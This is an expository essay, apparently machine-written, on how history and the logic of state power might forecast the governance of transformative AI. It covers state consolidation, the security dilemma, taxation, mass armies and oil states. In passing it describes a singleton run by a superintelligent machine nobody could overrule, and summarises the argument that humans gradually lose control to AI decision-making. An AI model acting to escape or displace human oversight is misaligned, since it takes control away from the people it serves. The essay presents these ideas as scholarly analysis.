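# What long-run history and the logic of state power can tell us about how transformative AI will be governed

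## The question, the terms and three ways of using the past

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies and societies at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI governance means the rules, institutions and power relations that decide who builds and uses AI, and on what terms. The forecasting question is who will decide what developers build, who may use it, and for what. Nobody has yet seen a political order form around transformative AI, so forecasters reason from history, using the growth of states, the rivalry of sea powers and land powers, the wars of strong states, and earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies. An equal part of the question is how much trust this reasoning deserves.

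Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to describe AI that would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. One of his more concrete tests was whether AI could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The charts show a far larger change after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The term is still imprecise, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.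 Transformative AI doesn't have to be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Karnofsky allowed for systems that excel in only a few fields, such as designing experiments, if their effect on the world were large enough.

Governance includes more than what governments do. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe includes norms and the behaviour of companies as well as laws, and uses self-driving cars as an example. Traffic-safety agencies, carmakers, insurers and courts all help decide how a driving program may behave on the road.

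### Four possible governors

Private firms may control transformative AI as they control most software, choosing within the law what to build, whom to sell it to and on what conditions. One national government may control it, either by running the work itself, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, or by taking command of the firms. Several rival governments may each control the AI on their own territory, with no authority above them. Or states may hand control to an international body. Later sections discuss which of these four outcomes is most likely, judging by history.

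The four overlap in practice, and they differ in who prevails in a disagreement. An institution's name is a poor guide to that. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that ran early communications satellites. But the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US government alone would decide ordinary matters. Major decisions, such as releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members.

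Private control of AGI may be just as weak. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* expects that if the first AGI project is private, the relevant government will step in hastily and without other countries. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks firms could stay in charge and argues that they should, with shares open to investors around the world and a government setting safety rules. His reasons are partly practical, since property law already exists and powerful people have a stake in it, while a new treaty body might take too long to set up.

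At the end of 2026, firms are ahead of governments in developing AI. Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lead in building the strongest models, followed by Chinese developers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 15. Private money pays for most of the work. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Bostrom knew of no leading effort run by a government or an international organisation, at least in public. The American and Chinese governments nonetheless treat AI as a contest. Washington has worked to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, and Beijing steers civilian technology to its army under a policy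 of "military-civil fusion". Segal thinks the Chinese state clearly controls its firms. Whether the American government controls its own is unsettled. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and declared the company a supply-chain risk even while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

### Terms from the study of world politics

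A great power is a state strong enough to contend militarily with any other state of its time. Athens and Sparta were great powers in the Greek world of the fifth century BC, but the island of Melos, which Athens invaded in 416 BC, was not.

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, rather than disorder. The political scientist John Mearsheimer says in the Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* that a state under attack has no international 911 to call. The Melians were in that position when Athens threatened them. In the dialogue that the historian Thucydides wrote about the confrontation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* discusses, they appeal to justice. The Athenian envoys answer that justice counts only between parties under equal compulsion,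 and Athens later destroys Melos.

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules that other states live by. The usual example is the United States in the twentieth century. *Hegemon and Hegemony*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes a hegemon from an empire because a hegemon does not need formal control over anyone. States under a hegemon still have no court above them, but they have to take the hegemon's displeasure into account.

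The security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with private life, where a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. For example, before the First World War Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, the British rightly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked how their own fleet looked to the Germans.

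Jervis found the same reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

### Three ways of using the past

Extending a trend means measuring something over time and assuming it will keep changing in the same way. A text on forecasting from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists this as one of the two most basic methods, along with historical example. It also notes that the forecast depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose a country's economy grew by 2 per cent a year for a long time and by 6 per cent a year over the past decade. Either rate could be taken as the trend, but after twenty more years the economy would be one and a half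 times its present size at 2 per cent and more than three times at 6 per cent.

Forecasts that assume growth will level off can also be wrong. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from May 2026, describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to a graph of AI capabilities from the evaluator METR early that year, but the growth continued. The essay recommends understanding the process behind the numbers. Someone who knows how fast an infection spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it can forecast an epidemic far better than someone with only a chart of cases.

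An analogy compares the new case with a single old one. Officials use analogies constantly. FPRI (2016), a foreign-policy institute, recalls that in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 the first Bush administration thought in terms of both Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and Vietnam. Munich was an argument for force and Vietnam an argument against it, so the choice of analogy largely determined the choice of policy. The favourite analogy for AI is nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, and defends them against the complaint that bombs and software have little in common. Hatz argues that we can also learn from the comparison's failures, by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

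Applying a general mechanism takes more work. The analyst looks for a cause that has operated in many cases, states the conditions under which it operates, and checks whether AI meets them. The security dilemma is one such mechanism. Another is that major innovations change what national power consists of, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes in *National Power After AI*. Industrialisation made factories and certain raw materials more important, and railways benefited countries rich in the ingredients of steel.

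Mechanisms are hard to apply because scholars disagree about the conditions under which they operate. Jervis holds that the security dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. After the Napoleonic Wars it was acute for Austria, which had strong neighbours on all sides, and mild for Britain, which was protected by the sea. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, a forecaster needs to know only that the United States and China are great powers, whereas Jervis's view also requires knowing how vulnerable each would be to the other's AI, which is much harder to find out.

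### One fact, three expectations

In 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb. Suppose that one country is likewise the first to have transformative AI.

A forecaster who works from trends would list when each state first tested a nuclear bomb: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. If AI follows the same pattern, the first holder will be alone for a few years, and then other states will follow one at a time until several rival governments each control their own AI. How many governments is less clear, because four new nuclear states in nineteen years, extended in a straight line, would make about eighteen by 2026, twice the real number.

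Someone who reasons by analogy looks for a modern counterpart to each part of the whole episode, with China in place of the Soviet Union and the AI companies in place of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another finds that between 1944 and 1951 politicians seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Someone reasoning this way would expect one government to control AI, an international body to be conceivable for a few years, and a rival to reject the offer. They would therefore think Beijing unlikely to accept a project in which Washington holds 52 per cent of the votes.

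An analyst who applies the security dilemma sets aside most of the detail of 1945 and keeps only the relation between a state with a decisive weapon and the states without it. The monopoly endangers those other states whatever its owner intends, and no higher authority can promise them protection. They therefore try to get the weapon too, and how hard they try depends on what they stand to lose by coming second. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country was safe enough to survive a Russian lead, while advocates believed a Russian lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The analyst would therefore expect governments to take control of their own AI developers and race if they fear for their independence should a rival get ahead. Governments that think they could catch up later would have less reason to take over the firms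 and more room to make agreements.

Dafoe estimates how much risk the rivals in the race would accept, using a standard model in which two rivals keep raising the risk of disaster until one of them gives up. On average, each accepts an expected loss equal to a third of what the prize is worth to it. A leader who valued victory as highly as he feared nuclear war would then accept up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war. The estimate assumes that leaders are rational, understand the game and can see what risks the other side is taking. Dafoe suspects that real leaders would do worse.

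The mechanism also gives a reason AI might not follow the nuclear pattern. Once a state could strike back after any attack, more warheads added little to its safety, and China made do with fewer than 300 for decades. Dafoe thinks each further advance in AI may keep bringing benefits. If so, the pressure to race would not ease as it did with warheads.

These three forecasts all focus on governments because they start from the atomic bomb, which no company owned in 1945. Dafoe also groups AI with electricity and the steam engine as a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of an economy and that keeps improving. An analyst who started from either of those would include private firms from the beginning.

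## Long-run growth and the size of states

Steam and electricity are part of a much longer record of growth, and some forecasters start with the whole record. In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Ian Morris compares Eastern and Western societies over the 15,000 years since the last ice age using a single score, his index of social development. The index adds up four traits: organisation, information technology, the capacity to make war, and the energy each person captures as food, fuel and raw materials. Morris adapted the approach from the United Nations' measure of human development. He gauges organisation by the size of the largest city, which archaeologists can estimate even where no writing survives. The highest value of each trait in the year 2000 earns 250 points, so a region that led the world in all four would have scored 1,000. The West scored a little over 900. In a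 review of the book, Eric Jones notes that energy capture has the largest effect on the score.

Ice-age societies scored close to zero, so the rise since then is about 900 points. Morris extended the lines forward, as he explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. If both regions keep growing at recent rates, the East catches up with the West in 2103, at around 5,000 points. One century would then bring more than four times as much development as the whole period since the ice age. (Morris has elsewhere said nine times, but 4,000 divided by 900 is about four and a half.)

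A fivefold rise in a century takes growth of only 1.6 per cent a year. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris, worked out how much the world economy would grow in a century at two higher rates. At 3.5 per cent a year, it would double about every 20 years and end up 31 times as large. At 10.5 per cent, it would double every seven years and end up about 22,000 times as large. Wiblin considers the higher rate because growth has accelerated before, once with farming and again around 1700 to 1800, the second time by a factor of between three and ten. Morris agrees that growth has accelerated over the long run, but two earlier accelerations are a weak basis for predicting the size or date of a third.

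Morris doesn't expect the future to simply continue the recent past, but he prefers long trends to a description of the present, partly because short periods hide those trends. On an ordinary graph his index is flat until about 1800 and then shoots up, while a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, shows it climbing for thousands of years. He also thinks that people who imagine a larger version of the present miss how growth changes the way societies are organized. An ice-age forager could have grasped that the economy would become 30 times larger, but would hardly have guessed that this required permanent villages, chiefs and kings.

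Morris warns against assuming that tomorrow will resemble today with a story about a turkey on a farm. Every morning for more than 300 days, the turkey goes out, eats its corn and comes to no harm, and on Thanksgiving it decides that going out is safe. The story is also a warning against extrapolating trends, because the turkey had an unbroken run of data but didn't know why the farmer was feeding it. Morris accepts this, and wants forecasters to study the forces that drive a trend and the forces that can break it. Development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries. A Roman who projected the empire's growth forward from AD 100 would have been badly wrong about western Europe for most of the next thousand years.

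### Fewer and larger states

The index measures how much a society can do, but not who rules it. Morris addresses that in his book *War! What Is It Good For?*, which he discussed with Wiblin and Harris (2022) in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*. In his account, conquerors built larger states and then wanted subjects who farmed and paid taxes instead of killing one another. So they threatened anyone who used violence with far worse violence, much as Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century. Morris thinks this was the main reason rates of violent death fell. Some wars had the opposite effect, when better military technology let nomads raid empires and break them up.

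Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured how states grew, using the coloured patches in historical atlases. A plain count of states would be misleading, because it gives the Vatican City the same weight as Russia, which has almost 40 million times as much land, as the economists Moriguchi and Sng (2022) point out. Taagepera used an "effective number" instead:

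N = A² / Σ Aᵢ²

A is the area of the world's dry land outside Antarctica, and Aᵢ is the area of each state. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land have an effective number of 3, the same as three states of equal area.

By this measure the world had perhaps a million separate political units before the first large states formed around 3000 BC. It had 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. Much of the fall came in jumps, one after the unification of Egypt and another after about 650 BC, when the Persian kings found ways to give provincial governors real power without losing control of them, and sped up messages with relay stations. Taagepera sees a probable third jump after 1600, which he connects with the compass and later the telegraph. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People, Fewer States*, name the three kinds of empire after the runners, riders and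 engineers who made them possible.

The curve that best fits the areas is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. It accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of N. On this curve, N halves about every 365 years and falls to 1, a single state, around the year 3800. Past values have differed from the curve by up to a factor of ten, but even the bottom of that range doesn't reach 1 until about 2600.

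Extrapolating other trends gives different dates. Taagepera compares his result with earlier estimates by Robert Carneiro, who counted political units, and Marano, who used the area of the largest empire. A tongue-in-cheek essay, *One World Government by 2150*, extrapolates the size of the largest election on record, which has doubled about every 30 years, until it includes every living person.

| Trend extended | Approximate year | Source |
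| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters in the largest election | 2150 | *One World Government by 2150* |
| Number of political units | 2300 | Carneiro |
| Area of the largest empire | 3500 | Marano |
| Effective number of states, by area | 3800 | Taagepera |
| Effective number of states, by population | 4300 | Taagepera |
| Area and population measures combined | 4600 | Taagepera and Nemčok |

Projected dates for a single world state differ by more than two thousand years, too wide a range to be much use in planning AI policy. Taagepera and Nemčok, who have the longest data series, are also the most cautious. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they think a single world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000.

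The trend toward larger states is weaker than it looks from area alone. When Taagepera weighted states by population, their effective number fell to about 5 by around AD 100 and has shown no clear trend since. In 1995 it was about 15. Much of the later growth in area came from claiming deserts, steppe and tundra, and no unclaimed land of that kind remains outside Antarctica. To set a new record for area, a state would have to take territory from other states or merge with them.

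Political concentration has not kept pace with development. Most of the rise in Morris's social development index came after 1800, but the effective number of states by area was about 30 under the Mongols and 24 in 1995. If transformative AI speeds up growth, that alone is no reason to expect states to consolidate faster.

These measurements also rest on the assumption that states do the governing. Taagepera's figure for Britain in 1850 includes all of India, though the East India Company, a private firm with its own army, then governed much of it. If firms came to govern AI in a similar way, an atlas would not show it.

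Curves of this kind do not show causes. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) proposed that warfare drove the growth of large states, and tested this in a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. The simulated states gain and lose "ultrasocial" traits at random, meaning norms and institutions that help very large groups cooperate. Military pressure spreads outward from the steppe, the grassland of central Eurasia where nomads fought on horseback, and causes these traits to spread and states to become larger. The model accounts for up to 65 per cent of the variation between places in how long they spent under large farming states.

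The simulation reproduces where large states arose well, but it is less accurate about when they arose, as Bennett (2022) explains in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. It starts the pressure everywhere on the steppe in 1500 BC, although horse cavalry appeared only towards 1000 BC and spread gradually. It also misses the jump in state size after 600 BC and produces thousands of tiny states that do not appear in the historical record.

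In Bennett's model, a state expands until strong neighbours or long supply lines stop it. Its warrior elite keeps growing, so the spoils run short and a civil war splits the state in two. Each half has its own army and base, so between them they can conquer land the original state could not reach. In the model, these collapses are the main reason large states spread.

Both models deal with farming societies and weren't built to predict a world state, but taken at face value, they suggest that a world state would be fragile. In Turchin's model, large states hold together because they face enemies across a frontier, and a world state would have none. In Bennett's, states break up after they run out of room to expand, and a world state would by definition have no room left.

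### From larger states to a single authority

The argument from this history to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Political units have become fewer and larger over 5,000 years.
2. Better technology for sending messages and running an administration made this possible.
3. AI will let one authority govern more people and territory than any government can now.
4. Someone will use that opportunity, and the other states will be unable or unwilling to stay out.
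5. So AI may bring a single world authority.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule. Bostrom hypothesizes that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and cites the growth from bands to chiefdoms to nation states as part of the evidence.

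When size is measured by area, the record supports the first premise, with the qualifications above. The second premise is true of what technology makes possible, since Persia could not have governed its provinces without fast messengers. But the largest empires have broken up since 1925, even as radio, satellites and the internet greatly improved communications, so better communication evidently doesn't make people accept a distant government.

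There is a reasonable case for the third premise. An AI system that could draft regulations, audit accounts and answer petitions in every language would relieve a central government of much of the work it now has to delegate. But the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the trend can't establish.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will eventually emerge, by which he means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Such a state could leave culture, economies and local politics alone, and it wouldn't need a single army or a single leader. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his theory doesn't depend on the date.

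Wendt assumes that people and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights, and will risk their lives for it. Under anarchy they can fight for recognition, but their rivalry also produces better weapons, which make fighting more and more destructive. States at first grant each other no rights, then come to recognise one another's sovereignty while still fighting limited wars. When even limited wars become too destructive, they give up war among themselves, and later they promise to defend one another against any state that breaks the peace. That promise is voluntary, so a state can still withdraw and rearm, and nobody's recognition is secure until a common authority can enforce it.

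Wendt admits that the great powers have the least to gain from this last step, but he expects them to take it because weaker states and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, will acquire more destructive weapons and become harder to ignore. AI could increase this pressure by giving small groups the means to do great harm. But if one country keeps the strongest systems to itself, it will have less reason than ever to accept a common authority.

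Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Wendt replies that a despotic world state would not last, because subjects without equal recognition would keep struggling for it. That may have been true of past empires, but it assumes that subjects can still make trouble for their rulers. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to calling a world state "inevitable", arguing that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. The theory is also hard to test, because Wendt treats any reversal as temporary, so a century of fragmentation would not count against it.

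### Qin, Europe and the new states after 1945

China's Warring States period, from about 475 to 221 BC, is the best historical case for the fourth premise. Seven major states competed under anarchy until one of them, Qin, conquered the other six. In *Welcome To The New Warring States*, a magazine essay that compares the period with today's rivalries, Huang attributes the victory mainly to Qin's institutions. Qin had standard laws, reliable rewards for performance and harsh punishments, and so could mobilise people and supplies better than its rivals. The strategist Su Qin persuaded several of the other states to form an alliance against Qin, but they went on seizing cities from one another, and Qin exploited their quarrels and defeated them separately.

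Europe also had centuries of war between rival states, but nobody unified it. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each faced coalitions that held together long enough to stop them. So anarchy and constant war are not enough to produce a single state.

The most obvious difference is that the European coalitions held, but that itself needs explaining. Geography probably helped, since Britain could finance and join alliances from behind the sea, while Qin's rivals had no equivalent. The steppe may matter as well. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) finds that both factors predict where large societies developed, and northern China is much closer to the steppe than France or Germany. Military technology is a weaker explanation. Taagepera says that Qin used light cavalry to conquer its rivals, but Huang mentions that Zhao, one of the losers,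 had also remade its army on the nomads' model. Two cases are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

The number of states has grown since 1945. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and now has 193. Taagepera considers this a small interruption, because most of the new states are small and the effective number had risen only to 24 by 1995. The United States, Brazil, Australia and the core areas of Russia and China would all have to break apart for the world to be as fragmented as it was in 1500. The reversal matters more for the AI argument than for his curve, because it happened in the period with the best technology for governing at a distance.

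Nationalism and nuclear weapons help to explain why states have stopped growing. Wendt points out that most people in 1945 lived in empires that denied them full standing, and that they fought for independence and won it. He counts this in favour of his theory, since only peoples who have been recognised can freely join something larger, but it also shows that size does not make a state stable when the population rejects its ruler. If conquest made states grow, as Morris argues, then nuclear weapons should stop the growth, because they make it suicidal to conquer a great power. Wendt expects the same destructiveness to push states into a union by consent. In eight decades with nuclear weapons, states have formed the European Union and a number of alliances, but no great power has given up control of its own forces.

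AI could affect all of these obstacles. It might make unwilling populations cheaper to watch and police, which would remove one of the main costs of empire. With a large enough lead, a state might also use AI to disable its rivals' weapons or, as Qin did, to divide its rivals before they could combine. Huang imagines a leading AI system that neutralises threats before other governments understand them. Either development would break with the conditions that have kept the world divided since 1945. Neither would follow from the long-run growth of states, so a forecaster needs separate evidence that AI will bring it about.

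Huang also describes how a country could control others without conquering them. It could supply the systems they use for surveillance, logistics and administration, and they would keep their flags and parliaments but lose much of their freedom to decide. His early examples are LOGINK, a Chinese platform that collects data on ships and cargo from participating ports, and the contract under which the American company Palantir runs a data platform for England's National Health Service. Both are a long way from world government, and a customer can still cancel a contract. In the English case, the supplier is a company rather than a state. The number of states in Taagepera's atlases would stay the same however dependent countries became on such suppliers.

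## Why rulers have depended on their people

A ruler who conquers a territory still needs its inhabitants to grow food, pay taxes and fill the army. Many historians and political scientists think that elections, civil rights and public schools came partly from this need. If they are right, AI that can do the work, earn the revenue and guard the state would remove one of the main reasons governments have had to listen to their people. This matters whether a firm, a national government or an international body ends up controlling AI, because any of them could do so without answering to the public.

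### War, taxes and bargaining

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers fought one another almost constantly, and wars cost more than their own estates brought in. They could borrow, but lenders expected repayment out of future taxes. Taxes were hard to collect, because people hid their goods, moved them out of reach or rebelled, and no king had enough officials to search every barn. It was often easier to summon the people who had the money and ask them to agree. Those people wanted something in return, such as fairer courts or a say in how the king spent the money. Each new war brought another round of bargaining, and assemblies that met often built up procedures and rights that later kings found hard to abolish.

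In 1297, Edward I of England needed money for a war with France, and his barons and merchants objected to taxes he had imposed without asking. His government confirmed Magna Carta and promised not to take such taxes again without the common consent of the realm.

Tilly did not think war always had this result. Russia's tsars also needed money and soldiers, but they got them by letting landlords tie peasants to the land in exchange for service to the state. The tsars depended on their peasants at least as much as English kings depended on wool merchants. But a merchant could send his wealth abroad, while a serf could not leave the village. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Enslaved workers produced much of the wealth of the American South but had no say in its government.

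In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues define the "selectorate" as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" as the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition is about half the voters in a two-party democracy, but may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship. Leaders keep their coalition loyal with private rewards, such as cash and contracts, and with public goods that benefit everyone.

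A ruler who divides a budget R equally among the W people in the coalition gives each of them R/W. A budget of $1 billion comes to $1 million each for 1,000 supporters, but only $100 each for 10 million. If spending the same billion on schools and clean water is worth $300 to every citizen, a ruler who needs 10 million supporters does better to fund those services, and a ruler who needs 1,000 does better to pay bribes.

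The size of the selectorate, S, matters too. A supporter who deserts to a challenger has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition. When a small clique is drawn from millions of party members, its members are easy to replace, so they stay loyal and the leader can keep more of the money.

Clarke and Stone (2008) objected that the theory's statistical tests had not properly separated coalition size from democracy in general. When they corrected this, much of the evidence for a separate effect of coalition size disappeared. The theory's arithmetic is still useful for thinking about AI, because we can use it to ask how many people a ruler needs and what the ruler needs them for.

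### Soldiers

The need for soldiers has changed a great deal over time. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives figures for the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 years in which one of these countries was at war. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. Much of the early growth only kept pace with population, as armies took a little under 2 per cent of the population in each of the first three centuries. That share rose to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

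Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies to railways. Before railways, an army had to haul its supplies by wagon or take food from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. When they compared each country with itself over time, they found no jump in mobilisation after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war, the share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points. It fell by about the same amount after 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to do some of the work of large armies, though few of the wars in the data are that recent. The dating is not settled, since *Cliometric Approaches to War*, by Eloranta and Hoffman, treats the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as a turning point.

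This explains the size of armies, but the link between army size and political rights is looser. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, which fits the theory well. But Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 under a tsar who allowed no parliament, and Hitler and Stalin raised some of the largest armies in history. Onorato and colleagues also found that the share of people mobilised was a little over 1 percentage point higher in democracies. This could mean that military service wins rights, or that people with rights are more willing to fight.

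The period since 1970 is a partial test of what happens when the need for soldiers declines. The United States ended its draft in 1973. Democracy spread to southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe from about then, when it should have weakened if it had depended on mass armies. However, governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so only one of their reasons to bargain had weakened.

### Oil

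Oil-rich countries are a test of what happens when a government needs little tax. Political scientists call a country that lives largely on income from abroad, such as payments for its oil, a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. The comparison allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. The theory would predict this difference, since farming employs many people and the money seldom goes straight to the state.

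The effect was largest in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people discovering a field worth $10 billion a year. If its initial income were $800 per person, the country would lose 0.93 points over five years, compared with only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil-based growth may not produce the educated, specialised workforce that elsewhere pressed for democracy. Only the part about taxes reverses Tilly's argument, and John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross cites, doubted that part. He wrote that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but hardly ever demands for representation.

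Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) rejected the whole finding. Oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over a much longer period, often starting before it produced any. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Ross himself had reported, in a footnote to his article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for fixed differences between countries. Most of his other variables were not significant either, so his 27 years of data may have been too few for such a demanding test.

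Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and from about 1980 the harmful effect does appear. It isn't universal, though. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. The narrower claim that oil helps existing dictatorships last has the best support.

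Norway fits that narrower claim. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that applies the oil argument to AI, says Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per inhabitant.

Research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog allows a comparison of two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and oil freed both governments from taxing their people. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers, unlike Equatorial Guinea's, faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services.

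### From oil to AI

Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs people to run its offices and guard its rulers. AI might replace those people too. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that obedient machines would have carried out. *The Logic of Political Survival* calls the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition, and AI could shrink that coalition to the people who control the machines.

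For this to happen, AI would have to do most jobs more cheaply than people can, including physical ones. The profits would have to reach the rulers rather than stay with AI companies, as oil profits once stayed with foreign companies. The machines would also have to obey the rulers. None of these is certain, and the effect on jobs has been modest so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or by 16 per cent after controlling for other factors. Critics blame interest rates and other causes.

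People may remain useful indefinitely, as some economists expect, but their work could still pay very little. Seb Krier argues that there will be work for people as long as a person and an AI together achieve even slightly more than the AI alone. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine cite, points out that people have to eat and machines don't, so competition could push wages below what a person needs to live on. Workers in that position would have little to gain from a strike.

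Three texts draw political conclusions from this but differ on who loses power and to whom. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) is about elections. Garfinkel notes that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only two centuries. Following Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, he argues that industry made elites less afraid of voters, because a factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate and its owner gains from public schools. It also made elites more afraid of refusing people the vote, because workers in cities could strike, riot or resist conscription. Full automation would undo both changes. Most people would live on welfare payments, so they would have more reason to vote for radical redistribution but no means of forcing the rich to accept the result. Garfinkel thinks a major decline in democracy over centuries is more likely than not, and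 he proposes no remedy.

Drago and Laine expect the trouble much sooner, and they worry about investment in people as well as votes. In their view, states and companies pay for education, health and good wages largely because skilled people bring in taxes and profits. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would have less reason to care whether citizens were productive. The winners, at least for a time, would be the humans who owned or governed the AI.

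*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the winners may lose control as well. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people to function. Competition pushes firms, ministries and armies to hand decisions to AI, because those that hold back fall behind. Even if no AI rebels and no tyrant seizes power, a president may eventually sign laws that AI systems drafted, on the advice of other AI systems, without being able to judge the laws or the advice.

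Drago and Laine would disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about a future Norway that taxes its AI companies and shares the money fairly. Drago and Laine would count this as an escape, though they doubt that many countries could copy it. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, because Norwegians would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Even fair elections would not reassure them if AI systems shaped what voters believed and ministers no longer understood what their departments did.

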